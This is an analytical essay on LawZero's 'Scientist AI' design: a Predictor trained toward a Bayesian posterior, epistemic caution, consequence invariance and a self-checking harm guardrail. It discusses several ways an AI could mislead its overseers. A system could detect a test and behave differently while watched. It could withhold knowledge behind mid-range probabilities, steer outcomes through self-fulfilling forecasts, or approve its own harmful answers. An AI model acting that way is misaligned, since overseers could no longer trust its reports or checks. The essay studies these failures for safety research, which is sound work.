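The checker has to pick a case where the action should change. Under the earlier rule, the bridge must close when the probability of a fault is above 0.01. After an alarm, that probability is 0.27 under the old prior and 0.82 under the new one, so the bridge stays closed either way and the checker learns nothing. After a silence, the new prior raises the probability from about 0.002 to 0.02/0.78, or 0.026, so a bridge that was open should close.

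A checker learns more by trying many priors than by trying one. An alarm is 0.9/0.05 = 18 times as likely on a faulty bridge as on a sound one, so after an alarm M's probability of a fault is 0.5 when the prior is 1/19, or about 0.053. Robots that follow M should leave at that point. If they wait until the prior is 0.36, they are behaving as if the system had further evidence, about ten times as likely on a sound bridge as on a faulty one. If the hidden evidence were instead the alarming vibration reading from the earlier example, which was 24.5 times as likely on a faulty bridge as on a sound one, they would stay away until the checker had lowered the prior to about 0.0023. The gap between the expected and actual switching points therefore measures the strength of the hidden evidence, provided the system combines that evidence with M by Bayes' rule.

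The checker can also run the test in reverse, by leaving M alone, changing only the vibration reading, and watching the robots. M has no variable for vibration, so it will still imply 0.27. If the robots move, the information has reached them by another route. Saralajew and colleagues ran a similar test on the bird photographs, blurring the part that a concept referred to, such as the wing, and watching both the concept score and the predicted species. In a concept embedding model, the score fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely more than when they blurred a random area. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases, so the prediction depended on evidence that hardly affected the concept scores.

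Failing the test is much more informative than passing it. Parisini and colleagues conclude that a bottleneck network is certainly leaking if it gets worse when people correct its concepts, but that it may also be leaking if it gets better. Concept embedding models respond well to corrections partly because their developers make random corrections during training, and they can still leak more than networks that respond badly. Similarly, a developer could train the robots on altered priors until they passed the test, without removing the vibration component.

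The hidden component may also override M too rarely for a short test to catch it. A capable system might notice that a prior of 0.2 is far too high for a region where 2% of bridges have faults, infer that someone is testing it, and follow M until the prior returns to normal.

Passing also does not show that M is accurate. A system that pulls its robots off a bridge because of an invented prior behaves as the checker hoped, but it is acting on a false belief. The result applies only to the behaviour the checker watched. The robots might follow M while another component uses the vibration readings to decide which bridges the inspectors visit.

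## 2026: honesty redefined as closeness to a Bayesian posterior

A checker can test M by raising its prior and watching the robots, but the 2026 version of the Scientist AI has no such number to raise. The 2025 plan called for a world model that would write out theories and an inference machine that would average over them. The newer design relies mostly on one network, called the Predictor, which gives a probability for any statement put to it.

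Bengio and colleagues described this design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which they published in June 2026 and revised in July. Most of them work at LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025 to build the system. In their design, software first rewrites the training data to show who made each claim. The Predictor, written Q, learns from this data. Ordinary code, called the scaffold, then releases or withholds Q's answers.

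### Who said it, and whether it is true

The rewriting step, called contextualization, turns each piece of data into either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone has run, or a proven statement. A communication act records what a particular source said, where, and when. Most ordinary text becomes communication acts.

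| Original | Record | What remains to infer |
|---|---|---|
| "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward" | The Flat Earth Society's FAQ made this claim in 2025 | Whether the Earth is accelerating upward |
| "The bridge is safe" | The operator made this claim on Monday | Whether the bridge is safe |
| "Hello!" | Yoshua said "Hello!" | Nothing, since a greeting is neither true nor false |
| A program's output | The program printed this output | Nothing |

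The flat-Earth record is true whether or not the Earth is accelerating upward, because it states only that the society made the claim. As in the 2025 plan, the truth of the claim itself is a latent variable. The possible explanations for any record of a claim must include the claim being true, so Q has to assign a probability to the Earth accelerating upward as part of explaining why the society wrote that it does.

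In *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with text saying that the Earth is flat. They argue that an ordinary model would start to repeat the claim, while a model trained on contextualized data would mostly learn about the people who write such things. When Bengio made a similar argument on the podcast 80,000 Hours, the host objected that current models rarely fall for conspiracy theories. Bengio largely agreed, but said that they absorb biases that most people share.

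The labels alone would not prevent a large number of flat-Earth posts from misleading Q. If Q treated each post as separate evidence, twice as likely to appear if the Earth were flat, thirty posts would multiply the odds of a flat Earth by 2^30, or about a billion. If Q instead attributed all the posts to a single community whose members would write them whether or not the Earth was flat, the thirtieth post would not change the odds. Contextualization makes the second explanation available, but Q still has to learn it during training.

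Bengio said on the podcast that the system needs verified facts, mainly because they teach Q a form for stating facts. Once Q has learned this form from mathematics, computer programs and scientific data, people can use it to ask about politics or psychology, where nearly all the data are communication acts. If the form did not carry over well, he expected Q to give cautious probabilities, far from 0 and 1. But Q could also fail while giving probabilities near 0 or 1, if "X is true" came to mean "informed people say X" in subjects where it had rarely seen a verified fact.

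To rule this out, Bengio and colleagues rely on two assumptions, which they present as premises for experiments to test. The first is that explanations in terms of facts will come to dominate, because a single fact can explain what many people say in many places. The second is that Q will interpret factual statements as people intend them. Bengio and colleagues do not promise convergence on moral truth, so "torture is wrong" enters the data only as something a person said.

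Nobody has yet published an algorithm for contextualization. The paper lists what the algorithm must achieve, but some of the sorting will need judgement. The paper gives "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a fact, but elsewhere treats scientific theories that people have communicated as communication acts, so someone must decide which parts of science count as settled. A wrong decision could do serious harm because Bayes' rule treats recorded facts as certain. If the software recorded an inspector's report of "no fault" as a fact about the bridge, the posterior probability of a fault would be zero, and no number of alarms could raise it. Bengio expects a small percentage of errors to make little difference. That may well be true of Q's answers on average, but a single error like this one could still endanger drivers.

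### The Predictor, the Explainer and the target

Q takes a statement y and a context x and returns a probability, Q(y | x). In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, y is the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and Q might return 0.05.

Training pushes Q towards a posterior,

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n),

where D_n is the set of n contextualized records and P_0 is the prior. The prior covers causal models, which are programs that specify how each variable depends on others and on chance, and it favours short programs. To compute P_n exactly, one would have to weigh every such program by how well it explains all the data and then average their predictions. Bengio and colleagues require a training score J that is zero only if Q agrees with P_n on every question, but they do not specify J.

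Q can answer a question directly, or it can work with a second component called the Explainer. The Explainer proposes latent statements that might bear on the question, Q judges how likely they are, and the system averages over the possibilities. Suppose the bridge's alarm has sounded and the Explainer proposes "a train is passing". The calculation might go as follows:

1. Q gives a probability of 0.65 that a train is passing, since trains often trigger the alarm.
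2. Q gives a probability of 0.04 for a fault if there is a train and 0.27 if there is not.
3. The system draws many samples, about 65% of which include a train, and averages Q's answers.
4. The result is close to 0.65 × 0.04 + 0.35 × 0.27, or about 0.12.

This matches the exact answer for the earlier example in which trains set off the alarm. The system can return the statement about the train with the 0.12, so a user can see which statement it used. The Explainer does not have to be reliable in the way Q does, because if it proposes that a flock of geese has damaged the bridge, Q can give that statement a probability near zero. But if the Explainer leaves out a relevant statement, Q cannot correct the resulting average.

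Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses Q as a guardrail to estimate the probability of a specified harm with and without the release. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. Q estimates a 0.55 probability that they would, but also a 0.30 probability that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the scaffold returns "noprediction". The guardrail can withhold Q's figure but cannot replace it with a more reassuring one.

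### A definition of honesty without beliefs

Bengio and colleagues call Q honest if it approximates P_n and if the effects of its answers have not influenced those answers. Its answers should depend only on the prior, the range of possible models and the data. They summarise this as being "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic".

The definition measures honesty against P_n, which is what a reasoner with unlimited computing power would conclude from Q's data, rather than against anything Q believes. Q may contain nothing that corresponds to P_n. This avoids the dispute about whether the bridge system believes 0.27 or 0.9, but it also mixes competence with honesty. Suppose P_n for a fault is 0.27. A poorly trained Predictor that answers 0.50 misses the honest answer by 0.23, although it had nothing to gain. Another Predictor might adjust its answers to please its users and give 0.27 by chance.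 It would be closer to P_n, but it would break the rule against strategy.

An honest answer can still be wrong, either because Q differs from P_n or because P_n differs from the right answer. In the earlier case, false alarms are more common than the data suggest, so the right answer is 0.08 but P_n is 0.27. If Q gives 0.24, it is within 0.03 of P_n but 0.16 too high. Better training would move Q closer to 0.27 and further from the right answer, so only better data would help. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor accurate when it approaches P_n, interprets questions as intended and avoids false confidence. A Predictor could therefore meet their definition and still be wrong about the world.

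The larger change is in what a checker can do. With the small model M, she could work out 0.27 for herself and subtract. The equivalent test here would be

|Q(y | x) − P_n(y | x)| ≤ e,

but P_n exists only as a definition. No part of the system stores it, and nobody could average over every causal program that might explain a large share of human writing. Bengio and colleagues describe it as an "idealized intractable target" and leave the size of Q's error to future work. A checker can confirm that the scaffold released Q's figure unchanged, or that 0.12 is the right average of the numbers in an explanation. She cannot confirm that any of those numbers is close to P_n. Output match, which was the easiest of the three tests for a system with a readable model, has become one that nobody can perform.

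The target also depends on the prior. If P_0 gave each bridge a 5% chance of a fault instead of 2%, with everything else unchanged, the posterior after an alarm would be 0.045/0.0925, or about 0.49. An answer of 0.27 would then be 0.22 too low. Someone who wanted reassuring answers could choose a prior that produces them, and a Predictor that matched the resulting posterior would count as honest. This is strategic delusion again, now built into the standard for honesty. Bengio and colleagues ask for a broad and neutral prior, but they leave deliberately rigged priors and datasets outside the paper's scope.

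### How much of the reasoning people can inspect

Fornasiere and colleagues make a stronger claim about readability, that "predictions must flow through an interpretable structure" because the Explainer (which they call the generator) has to state causal hypotheses in words. They describe this structure as a causal model whose variables get their meaning from the use of the same words in many contexts. On its research page, LawZero likewise calls the system's predictions transparent, auditable and verifiable.

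The technical paper does not support "must", because it allows Q to answer directly from the network without the Explainer. Even when the Explainer takes part, the readable structure covers only some of the reasoning. In the bridge example, a user can read "a train is passing", check the average and object that no trains run at night, but she cannot find out why Q gave the train a probability of 0.65, because that number comes from the network's weights. Fornasiere and colleagues say that the causal model is only implicit in the network until the generator draws parts of it out.

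The explanation is therefore closer to one of Entailer's chains than to MYCIN's rules. Fornasiere and colleagues also describe the arrangement as a bottleneck, but concept bottleneck models leaked information through their named concepts. A written explanation still has an advantage over a bare 0.12 because it gives people something specific to dispute.

### Epistemic caution

Since nobody can guarantee that Q equals P_n, Bengio and colleagues try to rule out the most dangerous kind of error, which is confidence that the evidence does not justify. They call this property epistemic caution. It depends on a number ρ between 0 and 1. Q fails on a question if

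Q(y | x) > 1 − ρ/2 while P_n(y | x) < 1 − ρ, or

Q(y | x) < ρ/2 while P_n(y | x) > ρ.

With ρ = 0.1, an answer above 0.95 fails if P_n is below 0.9, and an answer below 0.05 fails if P_n is above 0.1. For the bridge after an alarm, P_n is 0.27, so answers of 0.04 and 0.96 both fail. But answers of 0.06 and 0.94 both pass, although 0.06 is less than a quarter of P_n and 0.94 is more than three times P_n.

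The full definition is stricter because it requires caution at every value of ρ. At ρ = 0.2, for example, the limits for Q move to 0.1 and 0.9, so 0.06 and 0.94 both fail. An answer that is too low still passes at every ρ unless it is less than half of P_n, and one that is too high passes unless its distance from 1 is less than half of P_n's distance from 1. For the bridge, anything from about 0.14 to 0.63 passes at every ρ, so a cautious Predictor can be far from honest even though caution protects people from false certainty.

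ρ also has to suit the decision. Suppose the bridge closes when Q's probability of a fault is above 0.01. If P_n is 0.09 and Q gives 0.001, the bridge opens at nine times the permitted risk. With ρ = 0.1, this doesn't count as a failure, because 0.09 is below 0.1. Setting ρ to 0.02 would catch it, because any answer below 0.01 then fails when P_n is above 0.02.

Proposition 4.14 in the paper says that, for any small ρ, enough training makes Q cautious, meaning that the share of questions on which it fails shrinks to zero. The proof is short:

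1. On every question where Q fails, Q and P_n differ by more than ρ/2. At ρ = 0.1, for instance, an answer above 0.95 and a posterior below 0.9 are more than 0.05 apart.
2. Assume that Q converges to P_n. More exactly, assume there is a tolerance that shrinks to zero as training continues, and that the share of questions on which Q misses P_n by more than this tolerance also shrinks to zero.
3. Once the tolerance is below 0.05, every failure at ρ = 0.1 is one of those misses, so the share of failures shrinks to zero too.

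The reasoning is sound, but it depends almost entirely on the second step, which assumes that Q ends up close to P_n on almost every question. If that holds, Q cannot be both far from P_n and overconfident on many questions. The paper does not derive this convergence from any training method, and a network too small to represent P_n well would never converge, however long it trained. The assumption also gives no rate of convergence, so nobody can use it to tell whether a particular Predictor has reached a tolerance of 0.05 or is still at 0.4.

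The guarantee also gives less weight to questions people rarely ask, so it permits failures on them. If one question in ten million is about a particular bridge, Q can be badly overconfident about that bridge with almost no effect on the total. Bengio and colleagues compare this to a well-established scientific theory that fails in new conditions. They recommend wider safety margins where mistakes would be serious.

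One way to set such margins is to query Q about P_n itself. The prior and the data determine P_n, so a statement such as "the posterior probability of a fault is below 0.3" is either true or false, even if nobody can work out which. Q might output 0.27 for the original question but assign this statement a probability of only 0.6, which would be a sign that it has not determined the posterior precisely. Bengio said on the podcast that the system would give a confidence interval with each answer, so that a guardrail could reject questions on which Q's uncertainty was high. This would be useful, but the same network produces both the answer and the estimate of its accuracy, so a Predictor that is wrong about the bridge may also be wrong about how close it is to P_n.

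### What researchers can test

Nobody can compare Q with P_n on most real questions, but researchers can look for answers that no honest Predictor would give. Bengio and colleagues propose the first five kinds of test in the table for any working version and list calibration among the measures a developer could use.

| Test | Example | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Factual form against reported speech | "The bridge has a fault" and "The operator says the bridge has a fault" | The answers move together even when the operator is known to hide faults |
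| Paraphrase and translation | The same statement in English and French | The probabilities differ |
| Contradiction | "The bridge has a fault" and "The bridge has no fault" | The probabilities do not add up to 1 |
| Entailment | "The bridge has a cracked girder" and "The bridge has a fault" | The first statement gets the higher probability |
| Unfamiliar subjects | Factual questions about politics, where the data are mostly communication acts | Q stops separating what is true from what people say |
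| Calibration on observed facts | Sensor readings that Q did not train on | Far fewer than 90% of the statements given 0.9 are true |

The comparison between factual form and reported speech is the most useful addition because it tests the design's central claim. A model that had only learned to imitate people would have trouble distinguishing a fact from a report of what someone said. But the test could miss a human simulator, which would treat "the bridge has a fault" as meaning "a careful inspector would report a fault".

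The imaginary system that played down the bridge's alarm would pass the tests for paraphrase, contradiction and entailment. Checking calibration also compares the system's probabilities with outcomes, but only for things that somebody eventually observes. People most want the Scientist AI to estimate latent variables, such as intentions, that nobody observes.

Researchers could test a Predictor directly in small artificial worlds, such as the earlier game with ten levers, because a computer can work out their posteriors exactly. They could train the Predictor on records from one of these worlds, including false claims by simulated players, and measure its distance from P_n on every question. Good results would show that the training method can find a posterior when the world is simple. These would be the first measurements of honesty as the paper defines it, though they would not give the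 error for a Predictor trained on the internet.

### What LawZero has built

In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed no experiments on the Predictor. Its only experimental paper found that existing language models can tell, often with perfect accuracy, when someone has masked part of their internal activity or added noise to it. This result doesn't show whether a Predictor would approximate P_n.

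Before the theory paper came out, Bengio told 80,000 Hours about two kinds of experiments his team planned. The first would train models with fewer than about 10 billion weights from scratch on contextualized data and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same sources. The second would continue training a larger existing model with the new objective and data, and measure whether it gave deceptive answers less often. The second is much cheaper and would produce a more capable system, but the paper's guarantees would not apply to it because they assume that Q does not start from an existing language model.

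The team had already found that a little extra training on anything at all lowered the benchmark scores of most openly available models. Bengio suspects that developers had fitted the models too closely to the benchmarks. If so, a drop in scores after Scientist AI training would not show that honesty had reduced the model's real ability, and the team will need another way to measure any such loss.

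LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core components at scale. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November, reported that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The first use would be a guardrail that blocks risky actions by other companies' AI agents. A guardrail needs to estimate the probability of harm well, which is a narrower requirement than answering every question honestly. Developers could learn a good deal from its mistakes.

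### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The questions so far have each had one honest answer, even if nobody could compute it. When a forecast changes the outcome it predicts, there may be several honest answers or none.

Suppose a widely trusted system publishes the probability that a bank will fail this week. If the figure is below 0.5, depositors stay calm and the true chance of failure is 0.05. If the figure is 0.5 or higher, they rush to withdraw their money and the true chance is 0.95. Forecasts of 0.05 and 0.95 would therefore both be correct once published. A forecast of 0.30 would be wrong, because publishing it would make the chance 0.05.

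Bengio and colleagues deal with this by treating the release of a forecast as an action. The system should release q only if

q = Q(y | x, do(release q)),

which means that Q would still give the probability q after taking into account the effect of releasing it. The "do" marks something the system brings about, like a crew disconnecting the bridge's alarm, so the decision to release 0.95 is no evidence about the bank's past accounts. It changes Q's beliefs only about what happens next.

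During training, Q learns to answer questions such as "how likely is the bank to fail if the system releases 0.30?", each of which has one answer under P_n, so it never has to choose between 0.05 and 0.95. The scaffold makes that choice at release. Bengio and colleagues require it to use explicit rules that people can audit. One rule they allow is to prefer the forecast that leads to a lower probability of harm. Under that rule, the system would release 0.05 and the bank would probably survive.

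Fornasiere and colleagues suggest another rule, choosing the least committal forecast about the future. That would not settle this case, because 0.05 and 0.95 are equally far from an even chance. The rule about harm also has gaps. On the podcast, Bengio gave the example of an election in which voters back whichever candidate the system predicts will win. Unless the designers have listed one candidate's victory as a harm, the rule gives the system no reason to predict one winner over the other.

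The advantage of this arrangement is that the choice is made in code that people can read, rather than hidden in the network's weights. But honesty no longer determines the answer. A depositor who reads a forecast of 0.05 has no way of knowing that 0.95 would have been equally honest. The system could tell her both figures and what each depends on, but that might start the run on the bank.

There may also be no consistent forecast. Suppose a bridge has a 0.95 chance of failing its next inspection if left alone and a 0.05 chance if repaired, and engineers will repair it only if the system puts the chance at 0.5 or higher. Any single figure the system releases will then be wrong. Bengio and colleagues would let the scaffold release the figure with the smallest error, which here is 0.5, even though releasing it makes the true chance 0.05. It seems better to give a conditional answer of 0.95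 without repairs and 0.05 with them, which would be correct whatever the engineers did. Q needs both numbers anyway.

An older proposal avoids the problem by having the AI predict what would happen if nobody read its forecast. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) calls this design a counterfactual oracle. On a small, random share of questions, the system hides the oracle's answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for being right. On all other questions, people read the answer but the oracle gets no reward. Influencing readers therefore can't increase its reward, and it scores best by predicting what would happen without them.

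They tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Each company made a fixed profit if nobody saw the prediction. If people saw it, the profit became 70% of that amount plus 60% of the prediction. For a company that would otherwise make 6, the network learned to predict 6, and publishing this raised the profit to 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones.

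A system that followed the consistency rule of Bengio and colleagues would instead look for a forecast that stays correct after publication. Such a forecast can change the outcome more than the counterfactual oracle's does. For the same company, it is 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. Publishing it moves the company's profit by 4.5, while publishing the counterfactual oracle's forecast moves it by only 1.8.

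The oracle can learn only about outcomes that someone can measure after hiding its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that it can usefully predict whether a medical treatment will work only if people try the treatment in the cases where the answer is hidden. The Scientist AI would learn from a fixed set of past records, so it could also answer questions about latent variables and about events that nobody will check. But training can't directly test its answers to "what if the system released q?" unless the records contain similar cases. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up small artificial examples of forecasts that affect their own outcomes and adding the results to the data. Fornasiere and colleagues call the accuracy of such what-if answers an open problem.

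## 2026: whether hidden beliefs in the Predictor could still cause harm

The Predictor is supposed to approximate the posterior P_n, but nobody can compare its answers with P_n to check whether it knows more than it reports. Bengio and colleagues concede that its hidden layers could hold conclusions that never appear in its answers. This would not violate epistemic caution, which rules out only unjustified confidence. They say their design only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), but argue that the system would still be safe because training is extremely unlikely to produce a Predictor that causes serious harm.

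### What putting beliefs into words achieves

In the diamond example, nobody knew which of the network's variables described the diamond. The Scientist AI's latent variables are instead sentences, such as "a girder has cracked". Training corrects the Predictor, Q, if the probabilities it gives these sentences are inconsistent with each other.

This means that training penalises some lies. Suppose Q gives a probability of 0.9 that a girder has cracked, and 0.95 that the bridge has a fault if a girder has cracked. The probability of a fault must then be at least 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. If Q gives 0.05 instead, training penalises the contradiction. Q could remove the contradiction by lowering its probability for the crack, but that would make its answers to other questions about the girder wrong too.

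The penalty works only on beliefs that the Explainer can put into words. A network might recognise a dangerous pattern of vibration that has no name, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such beliefs could stay hidden. The words might also change meaning. In the conference talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) named this problem when asked which part of the plan might prove hard. He suggested testing whether the sentences mean what an ordinary language model would take them to mean. This would catch large changes in meaning, but ordinary models learn from what people write, so the test could miss a human simulator.

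### Withholding and lying

Bengio promised that the system would not lie, though it might withhold knowledge, which is a weaker guarantee than a solution to ELK. He treated the Predictor as a classifier with three answers. A probability close to 1 counts as "true", one close to 0 as "false", and anything in between as "unknown". With enough data and computation, he argued, people could trust "true" and "false", but the network might still answer "unknown" about things it has worked out. In the worst case, the system would confirm only what people could have deduced themselves.

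*Truthful AI* defines an honest system as one that asserts only what it believes, so a system can decline to answer and still be honest, because it asserts nothing. The scaffold can decline by returning "noprediction", but Q always gives a number. Suppose Q's hidden layers have detected a fault in the bridge and P_n is 0.99, but Q answers 0.50. A driver would take this to mean that the system doesn't know whether the bridge has a fault, and a person who knew about the fault and said it could go either way would be lying.

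The answer is also dishonest by Bengio and colleagues' standard, because it differs from P_n by 0.49. But it passes their test for epistemic caution at every setting, because that test applies only to answers near 0 or 1. So the claim that the system will not lie holds only if everyone treats mid-range probabilities as refusals to answer.

Bengio considers this enough for safety, because people can refuse to act unless the system is confident that the risk is low. If Q's answer of 0.50 conceals a fault, the bridge rightly stays closed. If it conceals that the bridge is sound, the closure is an unnecessary inconvenience. The danger arises when Q confidently answers "safe" but P_n indicates otherwise.

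Bengio and colleagues therefore think that they don't need to extract everything the network has learned. A hidden process that pursued a harmful goal could act only through Q's answers. Either the goal would appear in the written explanations, where an auditor could find it, or Q would have to keep underestimating harm in a pattern that served the goal. They argue that training doesn't reward such a pattern and that one is very unlikely to arise by chance.

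### Training that ignores consequences

Many current AI systems learn partly through reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely if people or programs judge its results to be good. In the September 2026 post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio argued that this training produces goals nobody chose. Flattery is a familiar case, because people often rate text that tells them what they want to hear above text that is true.

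A system trained only to predict can have the same problem. LawZero gives the example of a footballer on Brazil's World Cup team who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a system rewarded for accurate predictions in the future might lie now to get more computing power, or try to make the world easier to predict.

To avoid this, Bengio and colleagues require consequence invariance, which means that training must not favour a Predictor because of what its released answers would cause. Developers may not reward it for real or expected outcomes, or keep whichever version made the best forecasts after release. They may train it to predict consequences, including harmful ones, and correct it when its predictions differ from P_n. If a released answer changes the world, records of that change can enter the data only for a later training run.

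Developers might do this by splitting training into two parts. Q would first learn explanations from records of the past, then use them to predict the future. Errors in those predictions could not change the explanations. Bengio and colleagues have not yet shown that this split meets their formal definition.

That definition uses swaps, which exchange some future outcomes for others while leaving the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if it gives the same answer to a question and to its swapped version. Bengio and colleagues prove that P_n has this property.

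A random walk shows how a forecast can affect its own outcome. A marker moves one step left or right along a line of numbered positions, and before each step the system releases its probability that the marker will move right. If that probability is between 1/4 and 3/4, it becomes the true one, so a forecast of 0.7 makes the marker move right with probability 0.7. Many different forecasts would therefore be accurate, and a system with a hidden goal could choose among them to steer the marker without ever being wrong.

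Swapping left and right rules out some kinds of steering. If Q gives 0.7 for a step right at position 3, it must give 0.7 for a step left at position −3, and so 0.3 for a step right there. Forecasts for a step right at opposite positions must therefore add up to 1, so the forecast at position 0 must be 0.5. The table shows two ways of steering.

| Position | Chance of a step right when steering to 5 | Chance of a step right when steering to 0 |
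|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Consequence-invariant? | No | Yes |

A consequence-invariant Predictor cannot steer the marker to 5 from every starting position, but it can steer it to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. In a second version of the example, the positions form a circle and the marker shifts by an unknown random amount after release. Every position is then equally likely, so the Predictor cannot favour any of them.

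The example depends on a prior that treats all released forecasts as equally likely. The protection also requires an equally probable alternative outcome that people can describe in a question. A step left is an obvious alternative to a step right, but for "the system escapes human control", the only equally probable alternatives might be combinations of unrelated chance events that no short sentence could describe. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but do not analyse it.

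The paper imposes the formal requirement on the training process, not the finished Predictor, because any real network will make uneven errors. According to the paper, it is also difficult to test from outside whether training meets the requirement. Consequence invariance removes a reason for Q to learn to steer people, but Q might still give harmful answers for some other reason.

### The guardrail's arithmetic

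The guardrail takes Q's estimates of the probability of harm with and without releasing the answer. It converts both to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by a threshold α or more. For example, if releasing an answer raises the probability of harm from 0.01 to 0.02, the log-odds rise by about 0.70, from −4.60 to −3.89, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 withholds the answer.

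| Probability of harm if withheld | Probability of harm if released | Rise in log-odds | Decision at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.70 | Withhold |
| 0.000001 | 0.000002 | 0.69 | Withhold |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.44 | Release |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | Release |

For rare harms, this threshold works almost like a limit on the ratio of the two probabilities, which suits unlikely disasters. But when the risk is already high, it allows an answer that raises the risk by ten percentage points.

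The last row of the table shows that withheld knowledge can still be dangerous. If Q outputs 0.50 for both questions instead of its actual estimates, the difference is zero and the scaffold releases the answer. Bengio's policy of refusing to act when the system is unsure would block that answer. To do the same, a guardrail based on the difference would also need a limit on the probability of harm itself, or on Q's uncertainty about it. Bengio and colleagues recommend withholding answers when uncertainty is large, but the rule they analyse does not include this.

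The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice. If drivers cross the bridge unless the system warns them, withholding a warning could kill someone. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need separate analysis.

Small increases can also add up. Ten answers that each raise the log-odds by 0.4 would all pass, but together they would raise the probability of harm from 0.01 to about 0.36. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second threshold, A_safe, for the combined effect of the system's answers. They assume that a guardrail using P_n itself would stay below A_safe, and say that developers must check this for each use.

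Both harm estimates come from the same Predictor whose answer the guardrail is checking. If the Predictor wrongly rates its answer as harmless, the guardrail will approve it. The host of the 80,000 Hours podcast raised a similar problem with Anthropic's use of its model Mythos to monitor itself, asking why a company would trust a model to do that if it did not trust the model in the first place. Bengio agreed, and he had earlier compared a dishonest guardrail to a prison guard who can be corrupted. He thinks the Scientist AI is different because its training makes it honest. That may be right, but if the training fails, the guardrail provides no independent protection.

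### A bound on the chance of a dangerous Predictor

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if releasing its answers behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm under P_n by more than A_safe, compared with never answering. Training starts with random weights and involves chance throughout, so it could produce many different Predictors. Theorem 5.26 limits the probability that it produces a dangerous one.

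The proof sorts all possible Predictors into bands according to their training score J, which is zero for a Predictor that matches P_n and positive for all others. It uses two quantities:

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the weights are random, before training.
- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous share of any band.

The theorem states that, at every step of training,

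probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The proof takes four steps:

1. The probability of a dangerous Predictor is the average of the dangerous shares of all the bands, weighted by how likely training is to be in each band.
2. The dangerous share of a band during training is at most C_bad times its share before training.
3. The share before training is at most R_shell.
4. Every band's share is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell, and so is the average.

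Suppose one Predictor in a billion is dangerous before training, so R_shell is 10^−9. If training can make the dangerous share up to a million times larger, the bound is 10^6 × 10^−9 = 10^−3, or one chance in a thousand. If it can make the share up to a billion times larger, the bound is 10^9 × 10^−9 = 1, which is uninformative because no probability is greater than 1.

Bengio and colleagues say the theorem is just algebra once one accepts its main condition, that C_bad is finite. They also assume that training never reaches Predictors that had no chance of appearing at the start. Under that assumption, and with a finite number of bands, some finite C_bad always exists. The theorem is therefore sound, but it is useful only if the product is small. They acknowledge that nobody can compute either term directly in practice.

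They expect C_bad to be small because of consequence invariance. Training has no signal that points towards dangerous Predictors, so it could favour them only if danger happened to correlate with something training does respond to, such as a good fit to the data. This is a reasonable argument that training would not push towards dangerous Predictors, but it does not estimate how often training might favour them by accident.

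For R_shell, Bengio said on the podcast that not much evil could come from a network with random weights. This is true of a typical random network, which can do almost nothing, but the theorem compares Q with random networks that happen to predict equally well. Late in training, when Q predicts well, such networks are so rare that nobody has ever drawn one by chance, and we do not know how many of them would be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues recognise that they need the stronger claim that not much evil could come from the random networks in any band.

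The supporting argument is geometric. Suppose Q answers a million questions, and the harm depends on its errors on 10,000 of them. If the vector of errors is equally likely to point in any direction in a million-dimensional space, the 10,000 critical questions account for 1% of the total squared error on average. By the formula in the paper's appendix, the chance that this share reaches 2% is below 10^−849. In a space this large, errors are extremely unlikely to concentrate on one small set of questions by chance.

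But a trained network is more likely to make some errors than others. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate can fail if many Predictors with similar training scores share the harmful errors. R_shell could also be much larger if a developer started with an existing language model, which would already have learned to imitate people who deceive others. Bengio expects that LawZero's early versions will probably not satisfy the theorem's conditions.

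Readers who reject the argument about C_bad can rely on a simpler result in the paper. If Q converges to P_n, and a guardrail using P_n would be safe, then the system becomes safe in the limit. This result does not cover real Predictors, because none of them will reach P_n.

### Ten thousand wrong judgments

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the argument with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The harm they consider is severe damage to the mental health of 100 people who were well when they started using the chatbot. They suppose that to cause this harm, the chatbot would have to influence each person gradually, and the guardrail would have to wrongly approve 100 critical messages per person, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of the Predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000.

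Bengio used Go in the same way in his 2025 talk. If only one move in a hundred is good, someone who plays at random has a 10^−200 chance of making 100 good moves in a row. But a network trained only to predict strong players' moves, and never rewarded for winning, would make many good moves in a row because one learned skill would produce them all.

Harmful errors could have a common cause too. Suppose one Predictor in 1,000 has learned to treat slow emotional manipulation as harmless. Such a Predictor might make all 10,000 errors, so the share of dangerous Predictors would be about 10^−3 rather than 10^−20,000. The errors could come from ordinary gaps in what the network had learned, without any hidden goal, so consequence invariance would not prevent them. The lack of memory between questions would not prevent them either, because the same weights answer every question.

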